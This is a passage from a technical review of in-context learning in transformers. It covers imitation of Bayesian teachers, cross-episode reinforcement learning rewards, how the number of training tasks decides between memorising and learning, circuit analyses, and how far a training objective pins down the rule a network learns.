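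More exact inference did not reliably make a better teacher. It helped on films, but the student of the exact circuit teacher did much worse than the student of the approximate one. The exact teacher's student imitated the questions well but failed to assemble the final answer. Its loss on held-out synthetic data was also twice as high. Li and colleagues suspect that the exact teacher chose randomly between equally informative questions, which made the teacher's records harder to predict. A high loss of this kind need not mean poor imitation, since part of it is entropy that no student could remove.

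Each condition used a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. In the word puzzle, for example, the exact and variational teachers produced identical training data, yet their students needed 15.4 and 19.2 attempts when trained on actions alone. With written beliefs, the two runs nearly agreed. Informative questions had a large effect on circuits (42 points for students trained on actions alone), in the same direction as their effect on films. Students that imitated Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger language model, instead of the Bayesian teacher solved no circuits.

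Imitation also didn't teach the student to recover from its own mistakes. In about 2% of word puzzles, the student dropped the secret word from its written list of candidates. The teacher never does this, so the training data contain no examples of recovery. The student then repeated a single guess until it ran out of attempts.

Li and colleagues also trained students on two of the puzzles and tested them on the third. In all three combinations, the student's success stayed within chance variation of the original model's, and one student did worse than before training. They conclude that each student learned a procedure for its own tasks. Qiu and colleagues did report transfer, and the results may differ because these puzzles are less alike than the tasks in that study. The puzzles differ in what is hidden, the form of the answers and what the model may ask.

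### Reward across episodes

A designer without a teacher can reward success over several attempts at the same task, as in RL². *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Qwen3, a family of open language models. In its method, ORBIT, the model plays the same instance of a game three times with the full record of earlier attempts in its context. The reward $R$ is the number of successful attempts, from 0 to 3.

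For each game instance, the model produces four such runs. Training then makes the actions in run $k$ more or less probable according to

$$\hat A^{(k)}=R^{(k)}-\frac14\sum_{j=1}^{4}R^{(j)}.$$

If the four runs score 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best run is 1.5 above the average, so every action in it receives a credit of 1.5, including the moves of a failed first attempt if the run had one. The reward can therefore encourage exploration, but it also reinforces any useless moves in the same run.

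The training games were rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. Lin and colleagues tested the model on mazes and on Mastermind, in which the player has to infer a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses. They also trained a model on the same games with a reward for each single attempt. On the third attempt, the versions with 8 billion parameters succeeded at these rates:

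| Game | Original model | Single-attempt reward | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate rose from one attempt to the next in both games, while that of the model trained with the single-attempt reward levelled off or declined. A 14-billion-parameter version of ORBIT matched GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI, on average across the two games.

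The Mastermind result is evidence of transfer to a moderately different task, because Wordle also involves inferring a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses. On mazes, which are less like anything in the training set, ordinary reinforcement learning gained 23 points and the cross-episode reward added another 10. The cross-episode reward also increased exploration modestly. After failing the first attempt, ORBIT visited 4.7 new states on the second, compared with 4.1 for the model trained with the single-attempt reward and 1.6 for the original model.

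Adding up the successes also determines how much a model should sacrifice for information. Suppose that one strategy succeeds half the time on every attempt, while another spends two attempts exploring and then succeeds 90% of the time. ORBIT's reward favours the steady strategy, with 1.5 expected successes against 0.9. A designer who cares only about the final attempt would prefer the explorer. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, chose a reward with that aim. Their model writes a short reflection after each attempt for use in the next, and its reward for attempt $n$ is the improvement over the previous one:

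$$\mathcal{R}_n=R(\tau_n)-R(\tau_{n-1}),\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{R}_n=R(\tau_N),$$

where $R(\tau_n)$ is the score of attempt $n$ and $R(\tau_0)=0$. The intermediate scores cancel, so only the last attempt affects the sum. In training, however, Yang and colleagues discount the rewards of the following attempt by a factor of 0.6. A success on the first attempt adds its full value at once and later costs the model only 0.6 of that value, so early success still earns something.

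On WebShop, a simulated online store, MAGE succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the best competing method. When the model was rewarded for total success instead of improvement, it gained less than one point across attempts on WebShop. In ALFWorld, a household simulation, the two rewards led to similar results (91.4% and 89.8%). The way the designer combines the same scores into a reward can therefore change what the model learns, though not in every environment.

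Yang and colleagues count a task as solved once the model has succeeded on any attempt, so the reported success rate can't fall with more attempts. On WebShop, MAGE's rate rose from 66.4% after one attempt to 100% after five, but a model that learned nothing and had an independent 66.4% chance of success on each attempt would reach 99.6%. Real attempts at the same task are not independent. The competing methods were scored the same way, so MAGE's lead over them is better evidence of learning than its improvement across attempts.

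MAGE's tests on new tasks were also narrower than ORBIT's, using variants of the training environments and stronger opponents in the same games. For instance, after training on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes, the model solved 46.1% of those with three. On a shifted version of WebShop, it succeeded in 96.1% of tasks, compared with 68.8% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Reward constrains the learned rule much less than a teacher does. The Bayesian flight assistant gives a definite recommendation for any record of a user's choices, so a developer can use it to check the model on a new record. The reward in ORBIT is one of four numbers for each run of three attempts. Training took 100 steps of 64 runs each, so the rewards supplied at most 12,800 bits of information about how to behave. Strategies that succeed equally often receive the same reward, whether they search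 a grid from the left or the right, and whether they would revise a mistaken belief after one contrary observation or five. The reward never covered mazes, so even the best possible score on the five training games would leave the model's behaviour in a maze unspecified. That behaviour depends on the model's habits from pretraining and on how training happened to change them.

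## How the number of tasks decides between memorising and learning

Symbol tuning used 22 datasets and ORBIT used five games. When the set of training tasks is finite, a network could do well by storing the tasks in its weights, without being able to learn new ones. To find out when this happens, several groups have trained small transformers on anywhere from a few tasks to millions and then tested them on new tasks.

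### Three behaviours under one objective

The objective from the background section rewards low error on the training tasks, and a network can achieve that in three ways. It can memorise the tasks and answer from the query alone. It can use the examples to identify the task and then apply what its weights store about that task. Or it can learn the task from the examples, which also works on tasks absent from training.

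Kirsch and colleagues tell these behaviours apart by plotting accuracy against the number of examples in the context, separately for seen and unseen tasks.

| Behaviour | Accuracy on seen tasks | Accuracy on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising tasks | High from the first query, then flat | Low and flat |
| Task identification | Rises with more examples | Low and flat |
| Learning new tasks | Rises with more examples | Rises with more examples |

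They also allow for a network that is accurate on unseen tasks from the first query. Such a network generalises but does not learn from its context.

Memorising works only if the query itself reveals the task. A film review may do so, but a single input to a linear regression problem usually doesn't, because every task draws its inputs from the same distribution. On such problems, a network that ignores its context cannot do well even on the training tasks, so the choice is between using the context to identify the task and using it to learn the task.

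### Thousands of tasks from one dataset

Experiments of this kind need far more tasks than researchers can collect, so Kirsch and colleagues made them from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. To create task $k$, they multiplied the pixels of every image $\bar x_i$ by a random matrix and shuffled the ten labels:

$$D^{(k)}=\big\{\big(A^{(k)}\bar x_i,\;\rho^{(k)}(\bar y_i)\big)\big\},\qquad A^{(k)}_{ij}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1/N_x).$$

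Here $N_x$ is the number of pixel values and $\rho^{(k)}$ is a permutation of the labels. Every image of a seven might be labelled 2 in one task and 5 in another. The matrix scrambles the images but stays the same within a task, so two similar sevens remain similar. The transformer processed sequences of 100 examples.

An ordinary network, trained for comparison, saw one image at a time. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, as one would expect if it had to store each of them. By contrast, once the number of tasks reached $2^{13}=8{,}192$, large enough transformers could handle a seemingly unlimited number, including new ones.

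With few training tasks, the transformer's accuracy did not improve within a sequence, so it had memorised the tasks. With more, accuracy rose over the sequence, but only on tasks it had seen in training. With thousands, it also rose on new transformations of MNIST and on tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

Near the boundary between memorising and learning, the outcome depended on the random seed. Kirsch and colleagues trained a smaller transformer 32 times for each number of tasks, changing only the seed. Almost every run ended with either a high training loss and poor results on new tasks, or a low training loss and good results on them. Some runs began to reach the low-loss outcome at about 6,000 tasks, and all of them did with larger numbers. Two models trained on the same specification near such a boundary could therefore learn different rules.

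### Memory and the loss plateau

A model that learns from its context must store what it learns. A recurrent network has to fit everything into its hidden state, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier position in every layer, so its working memory grows with the product of the size of its attention keys, the number of layers and the length of the context. Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures and found that performance correlated much more closely with the size of working memory than with the number of weights. Architectures with equally large memories learned about equally well, even though their numbers of weights differed widely.

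Even with enough memory and enough tasks, training can appear to fail for a long time. On $2^{16}$ tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the loss on unseen tasks rose slightly, which suggests that the network was memorising small regularities in the training data. More tasks made the plateau longer. After 50,000 steps, some combinations of settings had produced learners, some memorisers, and others were still on the plateau.

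Three changes shortened the plateau:

- Larger batches gave less noisy gradients. They reduced the number of steps on the plateau, but the network had to process more tasks in total before it left.
- The gradients on the plateau were so small that a constant in Adam, the optimiser, kept it from scaling them up. Reducing this constant more than halved the plateau.
- Using one fixed labelling for part of every batch removed the plateau completely. The network memorised the easy cases first and then went on to learn the general ones.

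The fixed labelling also changes the prior, so the ideal predictor starts out expecting that labelling and needs some evidence to abandon it.

### How general is "general-purpose"?

Kirsch and colleagues call their model a general-purpose in-context learner, or GPICL. To test this claim, they trained it on $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) MNIST tasks, with a fixed labelling in 90% of cases. They then gave it 99 labelled examples from a dataset and asked it to label the hundredth. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, which would be about 10% for guessing.

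| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR10 | SVHN | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 | 10.2 | 100 |
| MAML | 53.7 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 17.4 | 11.3 | 99.8 |
| VSML | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 | 17.5 | 100 |
| LSTM | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 58.7 |
| GPICL | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 | 100 |

SGD is ordinary gradient descent, and MAML is gradient descent from starting weights chosen by meta-training. VSML and the LSTM are recurrent learners that, like GPICL, keep their weights fixed at test time. VSML is built from many small units that share the same weights, which makes memorising harder.

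The learned rule carries over to other datasets. After training only on digits, GPICL correctly classified more than half of the Japanese characters in KMNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, it did as well as a model meta-trained on Fashion-MNIST itself. It came close to VSML's performance without VSML's special architecture. The LSTM, which had to store everything it learned in a hidden state of 256 numbers, did much worse.

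GPICL was not much better than guessing on small colour photographs, whether of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) or house numbers (SVHN). Its 19.4% on CIFAR10 is clearly above chance, since each score is based on 768 predictions, but it is too low for most uses. Random projection may be partly responsible. It destroys the arrangement of the pixels, so a network trained on tasks made this way can't learn that neighbouring pixels tend to belong together. When Kirsch and colleagues first passed the images through a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45%, though much of that success comes from features learned from other photographs.

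The perfect scores in the last column come from an easy task. Each random dataset contained only ten distinct images with arbitrary labels, so the hundredth image had almost certainly appeared among the first 99, and the model only had to find it and copy its label. GPICL also learned more than SGD from a single pass through 99 examples, but SGD made only one update per example, and its best configuration was a classifier with no hidden layers. The comparison does not include a classifier trained on the same examples over many passes.

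"General-purpose" therefore means that the rule applies to many datasets, provided they have inputs of a fixed size, ten classes and about a hundred examples to learn from. The rule classifies inputs mainly by their similarity as raw vectors.

### Linear regression from a finite list

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) chose a problem for which they could write down both the ideal rule for identifying a task and the ideal rule for learning a new one. Each task is a vector $w$ of eight coefficients. The transformer sees up to 16 examples of the form $y=w^\top x+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2=0.25$.

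Before training, they drew a list of $M$ vectors from a normal distribution, and every training prompt used a vector from this list. The best predictor for these prompts is Bayesian with the list as its prior. It estimates

$$\hat w_{\text{list}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}},\qquad S_i=\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2,$$

which is an average of the listed vectors in which those that fit the examples best count most. If new tasks can be any vector from the normal distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression,

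$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs so far, $y$ holds their outcomes and $I$ is the identity matrix.

In one dimension, suppose the list contains only $w=1$ and $w=-1$, and the first example is $x=1$, $y=0.5$. The list rule gives $w=1$ a weight of 0.98 and estimates the coefficient as 0.96, while ridge regression estimates it as $0.5/1.25=0.4$. If the true coefficient is 0.5, the ridge estimate approaches 0.5 as more data arrive, but the list rule's estimate approaches 1.

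Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million prompts for each list length. Up to about $2^6=64$ tasks, its error closely matched the list rule's, and it did badly on new tasks. The list rule agrees with ridge regression when the list has enough vectors, but the transformer moved towards ridge regression at much shorter list lengths. It then clearly outperformed the list rule on new tasks, although it had trained only on tasks from the list.

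A threshold appeared when the list of tasks was kept fixed and more prompts were added. The extra prompts brought the transformer closer to the list rule with $2^{14}$ tasks or fewer, and closer to ridge regression with $2^{15}$ or more. At $2^{15}$ tasks, the standard run contained about 3,900 prompts per task, so the transformer had ample opportunity to memorise the individual task vectors.

At every $M$, no predictor has a lower expected loss on the training prompts than the list rule. A transformer that follows ridge regression has therefore failed to minimise its training objective, and it is useful on new tasks because of this failure. In the MNIST experiments, the runs that generalised also reached a lower training loss than other runs of the same network. Here the comparison is instead with a theoretical optimum that the network did not reach.

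The threshold depends on the model and its training as well as on the task list. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it, while more layers, wider layers and more coefficients per task raised it. For a transformer with four layers of half the width, it was about $2^{11.5}$, or 2,900 tasks. Enlarging a model without adding tasks may therefore make it only identify tasks rather than learn them.

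### Rules that change during training

In the smaller regression model, the rule also depended on the length of training. With $2^{10}$ tasks or fewer, the model first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. The step at which it came closest grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, so quadrupling the number of tasks $M$ about doubled the number of steps needed to reach that point.

The same reversal occurs on other problems. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on data that they could predict either from the context or from associations stored in the weights. The transformers first learned to use the context and then gradually stopped, while the training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets. Singh and colleagues point out that developers often train small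 models for longer than usual to save compute when running them, which may remove an ability that an earlier version had.

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied the change in more detail using Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each task was a ten-state chain with its own table of transition probabilities $T_n$, and each training sequence was 512 states long and came from one of $N$ fixed chains.

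They compared the transformer with four algorithms, which differ in two respects. An algorithm can record either how often each state occurs or how often each state follows another. It can then use this record either to look up the most similar training chains or to estimate the probabilities directly. Looking up chains by their transitions gives

$$p(x_{t+1}=j\mid x_{1:t})\propto\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n\,\Big[\prod_{s=2}^{t}T_n(x_{s-1},x_s)\Big]\,T_n(x_t,j),$$

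where $p_n$ is the share of training sequences that come from chain $n$. The bracket is the probability of the observed transitions under that chain. This is the list rule again, with chains in place of vectors. The direct estimate from transitions is

$$p(x_{t+1}=j\mid x_t=i)=\frac{1+\#(i\to j)}{10+\#(i)},$$

with $\#(i\to j)$ the number of times that $j$ has followed $i$, and $\#(i)$ the number of times that $i$ has occurred with a successor. If state 3 has had 20 successors and 12 of them were state 7, the estimate for state 7 is 13/30. No training chain enters the calculation, so it works equally well on new ones.

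To test whether the transformer used transitions at all, Park and colleagues shuffled the states in its input, which changes their order but not how often each one appears. If the predictions hardly changed, the transformer was relying on these frequencies.

When trained on $2^6$ Markov chains or fewer, the transformer did much better on those chains than on new ones. With more training chains the gap almost disappeared, but with $2^7$ it reopened later in training. After about 600 steps the error fell sharply on both training and new chains, then began to rise again on the new ones. The transformer had switched from estimating transitions directly back to looking up memorised chains.

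A transformer that looks up chains still learns in context, but in this experiment it loses the ability to learn *new* tasks. A developer who measured improvement only on familiar tasks would not notice the loss.

A transformer can shift partly from one algorithm to another. Park and colleagues report that a weighted blend of the four algorithms reproduces the transformer's predictions almost exactly, and that the dominant algorithm can change with the amount of training or the context length. Testing a model on short contexts may therefore be a poor way to determine which rule the same weights follow in long ones.

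### Why the general rule comes first

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the change from generalising to memorising during training as a balance between fit and complexity. It models a transformer's behaviour as a weighted mixture of a memorising predictor and a generalising one. Each predictor's weight depends on how well it fits the training data and how long a description it needs. The memorising predictor needs a list of tasks, which gets longer with every task added, while the generalising predictor needs only a rule of fixed length. The simpler rule has the advantage early in training. As data accumulate, the list's better fit to the training tasks outweighs its length, and this happens later when there are more tasks.

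Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, object that this account has to assume a preference for simple rules and fit its parameters to the observed behaviour. They tried to predict the change from the data alone. In their model, each of $D$ topics is a fixed set of probabilities for $K$ words, and a document consists of $T$ words drawn independently from one topic. A *specialised* predictor knows the $D$ topics and works out which one the document comes from. A general predictor gives word $a$ the probability

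$$\frac{C_a+1}{t+K}$$

after $t$ words, $C_a$ of which were $a$. With two words this is the coin rule $(h+1)/(n+2)$ from earlier in the report.

The general predictor is a simple function of the word counts with about $K^2$ adjustable numbers, whereas the specialised one depends on about $DK$ probabilities. By standard statistical theory, the extra loss from estimating such numbers is about half their count divided by the number of training words. Learning the general rule pays off once this loss is smaller than $G$, the average gain from using the rule instead of guessing all words equally. The numbers of documents at which the two rules should appear are therefore roughly

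$$N_{\text{general}}\approx\frac{K^2}{2TG},\qquad N_{\text{specialised}}\approx\frac{DK}{T}.$$

Only $N_{\text{specialised}}$ depends on the number of topics. With a vocabulary of 64 words and documents of 128 words, $G$ is at most about 0.42, so the general rule needs about 40 documents or more. With 32 topics, specialisation begins at around 16 documents, too early for the general rule to appear. With 8,192 topics, specialisation begins at around 4,096 documents, which leaves a long interval for the general rule.

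One-layer transformers behaved as predicted. With 32 topics, they matched the specialised predictor on familiar topics but did worse than uniform guessing on new ones. With 8,192 topics, they followed the general rule on both. When Cagnetta and Christensen plotted the loss against training words per topic parameter, $NT/(DK)$, the specialisation curves for different vocabularies and numbers of topics coincided without any fitted parameters.

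They conclude that specialisation will inevitably replace the general rule as the training set grows, unless a limit on the model's size or training prevents this. This assumes that the number of topics stays fixed. If new documents also bring new topics, $N_{\text{specialised}}$ rises with the data, and specialisation may never replace the general rule.

### Two circuits and two thresholds

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced how a two-layer transformer carries out the rules for Markov chains. They replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed.

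To estimate transitions directly, the transformer uses a circuit called an induction head. The first attention layer copies the preceding state into each position. The second layer finds the positions where this copied state matches the current state and averages the states at those positions, which gives the distribution of states that have followed the current one so far.

To look up a stored chain, the transformer uses a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states. The second averages these codes into one vector, and a later block combines the vector with the current state to retrieve the chain's probabilities. When the researchers took this vector from a chain B sequence and inserted it into a chain A sequence, the transformer predicted as if it were reading chain B.

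The circuits explain why earlier work disagreed about the cause of the threshold. Some researchers attributed it to the speed of learning and others to the capacity of the network. Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds, one for each cause.

The lower one, at about 94 chains, depends on whether the network is faster at memorising the chains or forming an induction head. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising slows down as their number grows. If the network's output is a blend $\vartheta\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\hat\pi_b$ of two circuits' predictions, training changes the share $\vartheta$ in proportion to $\hat\pi_a-\hat\pi_b$, the difference between the probabilities they gave to the correct state. The circuit that predicts better early on gains a larger share and then receives more of the training signal, so the other hardly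 develops. At 94 chains, some of the 64 runs with different random seeds formed an induction head quickly, while the others did not form one within 50,000 steps.

Two experiments tested this explanation by changing how quickly the network learned the induction head or memorised. Slowing the induction head's training, without altering what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold.

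The upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains, depends on the network's capacity. Between the two thresholds, the induction head forms first, but the network eventually memorises the chains and loses its ability on new ones. Above 7,000, the network apparently cannot store the chains well enough for memorising to be worthwhile, so the general rule should last. Gibson and colleagues couldn't observe this boundary directly, because a run that has not yet memorised might still do so later. They inferred it from how steeply the time before memorisation rose with the number of chains. A second estimate, from the share of chains the network had memorised, gave about 5,000.

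This would also fit the regression results, where larger transformers needed more tasks before extra training brought them closer to ridge regression. On this account, a designer who wants a network to keep a general rule through long training needs more tasks than the network can store, and a larger network can store more.

The same kind of circuit can store familiar chains or estimate unfamiliar ones, depending on its size and its training data. A simplified model with only the task recognition head learned a general rule when it was trained on enough chains and its averaged vector was large enough to hold the whole transition table.

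### How task identification develops

Even when all tasks are familiar, a network may learn to use only part of its context. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a two-layer transformer on just three tasks, each with a different assignment of 32 labels to 64 classes of items. The transformer saw four labelled examples and had to label an item that was not among them. It therefore could not copy the answer and had to work out which task it faced.

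Accuracy rose in three stages. At first the transformer did not use the examples and was right 30–40% of the time, about as often as choosing among the three tasks at random. It then used the labels in the context without their items, and accuracy jumped to about 75%. Finally, it paired each item with its label and reached 100%.

The labels alone narrow down the possible answers. Suppose there are only two tasks, every class has its own label, and no class appears twice in a prompt. If one task would label the query "4" and the other "9", and "4" already appears on another item, the answer must be "9".

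Minegishi and colleagues connect this middle stage with the finding that random labels barely hurt language models' performance, since a model that uses only the set of labels would be unaffected by wrong pairings. The connection is plausible but untested in large models. They also found that with several attention units in parallel, accuracy rose smoothly although the circuits still changed abruptly, so a smooth training curve does not guarantee that the rule is changing smoothly.

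### Variety in real images

These thresholds come from tasks a program can generate without limit. With real data, a designer has to decide what to collect more of. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Meta-Album, a curated collection of 30 image datasets from ten domains, such as plants, vehicles and microscopy. In each task, the model received five labelled images from each of five classes and had to classify another image.

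Each domain in turn was left out of training and used for testing. Going from 9 to 18 to 27 training datasets improved accuracy in every domain, though only modestly in microscopy, manufacturing and printed characters. Drawing each task from a single dataset worked about as well as mixing all the datasets, or better.

To find out whether the number of classes or the number of images mattered more, they trained on three versions of the collection and tested on six datasets from outside it, where guessing would score 20%. The small version has at most 20 classes per dataset. The medium version has many more classes but the same number of images per class. The large version has the same classes as the medium one but more images. They also trained a model on ImageNet for comparison.

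| Test dataset | Small | Medium | Large | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS (everyday objects) | 60.5 | 79.0 | 76.3 | 85.3 |
| CUB (birds) | 62.2 | 88.9 | 90.4 | 79.6 |
| Aircraft | 29.3 | 39.7 | 40.9 | 38.2 |
| Meta-iNat (plants and animals) | 58.4 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| EuroSat (satellite images) | 63.7 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 56.7 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 25.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 27.9 |

Adding classes helped on every dataset, by 6 to 27 points. The medium version also has more images in total than the small one, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of classes. But adding images to the same classes brought only small gains, which suggests that the extra images explain little of the improvement. ImageNet training was best on the two datasets whose classes overlap heavily with ImageNet's, and far behind on satellite images.

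The transformer received these test images through a feature extractor already trained on ImageNet, so none of them was wholly unfamiliar to the system. The results measure how well the transformer learned to use such features on new classes.

With extra images, accuracy kept improving for longer during training. On the medium version, accuracy on validation tasks peaked within 200 passes through the data and then declined, which Braccaioli and colleagues attribute to memorising. On the large version, accuracy rose more slowly and was still improving when training ended.

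## What the training objective determines and what it leaves open

With enough regression tasks on their training list, the transformers of Raventós and colleagues followed ridge regression rather than the rule with the lowest possible loss. A designer who has worked out the ideal rule for an objective therefore still needs a reason to expect that the network will learn it. The usual argument has four premises:

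1. One predictor has a lower expected loss than all others.
2. Some setting of the network's weights computes that predictor.
3. Training finds such a setting.
4. The training tasks represent the distribution that the designer intended.

The conclusion that the network follows the designed rule could mean that the network makes the designed predictions on contexts that are likely in training, that it makes them on all contexts, or that it also computes them by the designer's own procedure. Even if all four premises hold, they support only the first of these.

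### How well the premises hold

As derived earlier, log loss has a unique best predictor on every context that can occur in training. A reward objective, by contrast, can have several optimal policies. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on two-armed bandits. If the arms have the same prior, either one is an optimal first pull, so they compared the rewards of the trained and optimal agents rather than their action probabilities.

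Theorists support the second premise by constructing suitable weights by hand. Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, built a transformer that stores a set of reference functions. It uses the examples to find which of these the new task resembles and averages their values at the query. For $n$ examples and a precision of $\epsilon$, the construction needs about

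$$n^2\epsilon^{-q},\qquad q=d_f+\frac{3d_x}{\alpha}$$

weights, where $d_f$ and $d_x$ are the dimensions of the task family and the inputs, and $\alpha$ measures smoothness. A more varied task family can therefore require a much larger network.

Some networks cannot represent the ideal rule. Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks without a memory, which saw only a window of recent steps. Short windows greatly reduced performance. With a window as long as the episode, these networks performed almost as well as networks with a memory on some tasks, but on others their performance levelled off. When a network cannot represent the ideal rule, the objective favours the best compromise, in which common contexts count for more than rare ones.

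A construction shows that good weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, split a trained transformer's error into four parts, from the limited number of examples in the context, the limits of the architecture, the finite number of training tasks and incomplete optimisation. Their guarantee requires the optimisation error to be small but doesn't show that training makes it small.

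Optimisation can stall on a simpler rule than the intended one. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) reports that transformers trained on Markov chains first predicted from how often each state occurred, and that this delayed them in learning the transitions. When the researchers changed the training data so that these frequencies no longer helped, the transformers learned the transition rule faster, even when tested on the original data. A designer may therefore get closer to the ideal rule for one distribution by training on another.

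As for the fourth premise, Shi and colleagues calculated how the expected error on new tasks depends on the number of training prompts $\Gamma$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is at most of the order

$$\max\left\{n^{-1/3},\;\Big(\frac{n^2}{\Gamma}\Big)^{2/(q+2)}\right\}.$$

For a two-dimensional task family with one-dimensional inputs and $\alpha=1$, $q$ is 5, so halving the second term takes about 11 times as many prompts. The bound covers only new tasks from the training distribution.

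An experiment in the same paper shows how much the choice of distribution matters. Shi and colleagues trained one transformer on all quadratic polynomials in five variables, which have 21 coefficients, and another on a two-dimensional subset of them. Given four examples of a function from the subset, the first transformer had a squared error of 0.667 and the second 0.078. The second transformer had learned what the functions in the subset have in common, which helps only when new tasks come from that subset.

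More samples cannot show whether the designer chose the right distribution. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew the uncertainty exactly. Faced with an unfamiliar kind of task, such an agent still relies on the proportions in its training data. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents respond differently when they lack knowledge, and reports that these changes worked in simple decision problems.

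Deployed language models add a difficulty because developers usually train them on several objectives in succession. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) found that language models mostly struggled with different tasks than the Bayesian predictor did. Models also sometimes solved a task and then got it wrong after seeing more examples. In one model family, the number of these reversals rose from 9 in the base model to 39 in the instruction-tuned version and 54 in the reasoning version. In another, it rose from 35 to 60 to 69. Misleading examples can also make a Bayesian predictor abandon a correct answer, but the increase suggests that later training changed how these models update on new examples.

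### From average loss to single contexts

Suppose that the premises hold well enough for the network's expected loss to be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. If $P(D)$ is the probability of a context $D$ in training, query included, and $\mathrm{KL}(D)$ is the divergence between the ideal prediction and the network's prediction there, then

$$\sum_D P(D)\,\mathrm{KL}(D)\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(D)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{P(D)} .$$

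The same sum implies that the divergence can exceed a value $\delta$ on at most a share $\varepsilon/\delta$ of the contexts drawn in training. With an excess loss of 0.001, for example, at most 1% of contexts can have a divergence above 0.1, which is about the divergence from predicting a probability of 0.71 when the correct one is 0.5. This guarantee is useful for typical contexts, but for a particular context that occurs once in a billion draws, the sum only limits the divergence to a million, which is no restriction in practice.

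Proofs that a model will learn in context often assume more than the training objective guarantees. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) showed that a model trained on a mixture of hidden tasks can learn one of them from a moderate number of examples, if its predictions are within $\epsilon$ of the true probabilities after *every* possible sequence of tokens. The proof needs this condition because a few-shot prompt strings together independent examples, and such sequences are unusual in the training text.

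Wies and colleagues also assumed that every token has a probability of at least some constant $c_2$. A sequence of $T$ tokens then has a probability of at least $c_2^T$, so an average loss of $\varepsilon$ limits the error on each sequence to $\varepsilon/c_2^T$. For $c_2=0.01$ and a prompt of 50 tokens, the average loss would have to be below $10^{-100}$ for this limit to be useful.

### A coin that never favours heads

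In the coin example from earlier in the report, the designer drew biases uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose now that the designer draws them between 0 and 0.5, so no coin lands heads more than half the time. After 90 heads in 100 flips, the ideal probability of another head is

$$\frac{\int_0^{1/2}b^{91}(1-b)^{10}\,db}{\int_0^{1/2}b^{90}(1-b)^{10}\,db}\approx 0.494 .$$

Coins with biases just below one half explain the record best, so the ideal predictor treats the 90 heads as a very unlikely result of chance. The table compares this predictor with the earlier one for several records of 100 flips.

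| Heads | Ideal prediction, biases up to 0.5 | Ideal prediction, biases up to 1 | Chance of this count when biases stop at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 1 in 50 |
| 50 | 0.461 | 0.500 | 1 in 100 |
| 60 | 0.481 | 0.598 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 70 | 0.489 | 0.696 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 90 | 0.494 | 0.892 | 2 in $10^{19}$ |

Training can easily teach the network to keep its output below one half after 50 or 60 heads, because such records come up often enough. But training will almost certainly never include a record with 90 heads, since the chance of finding one even among a trillion records is about 1 in 6 million. If the network output 0.892 for such a record, its expected loss would rise by about $8\times10^{-20}$, too little to change a loss of this size in standard double-precision arithmetic. The network may still output 0.494, but only because what it learned from common records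 happens to extend that far.

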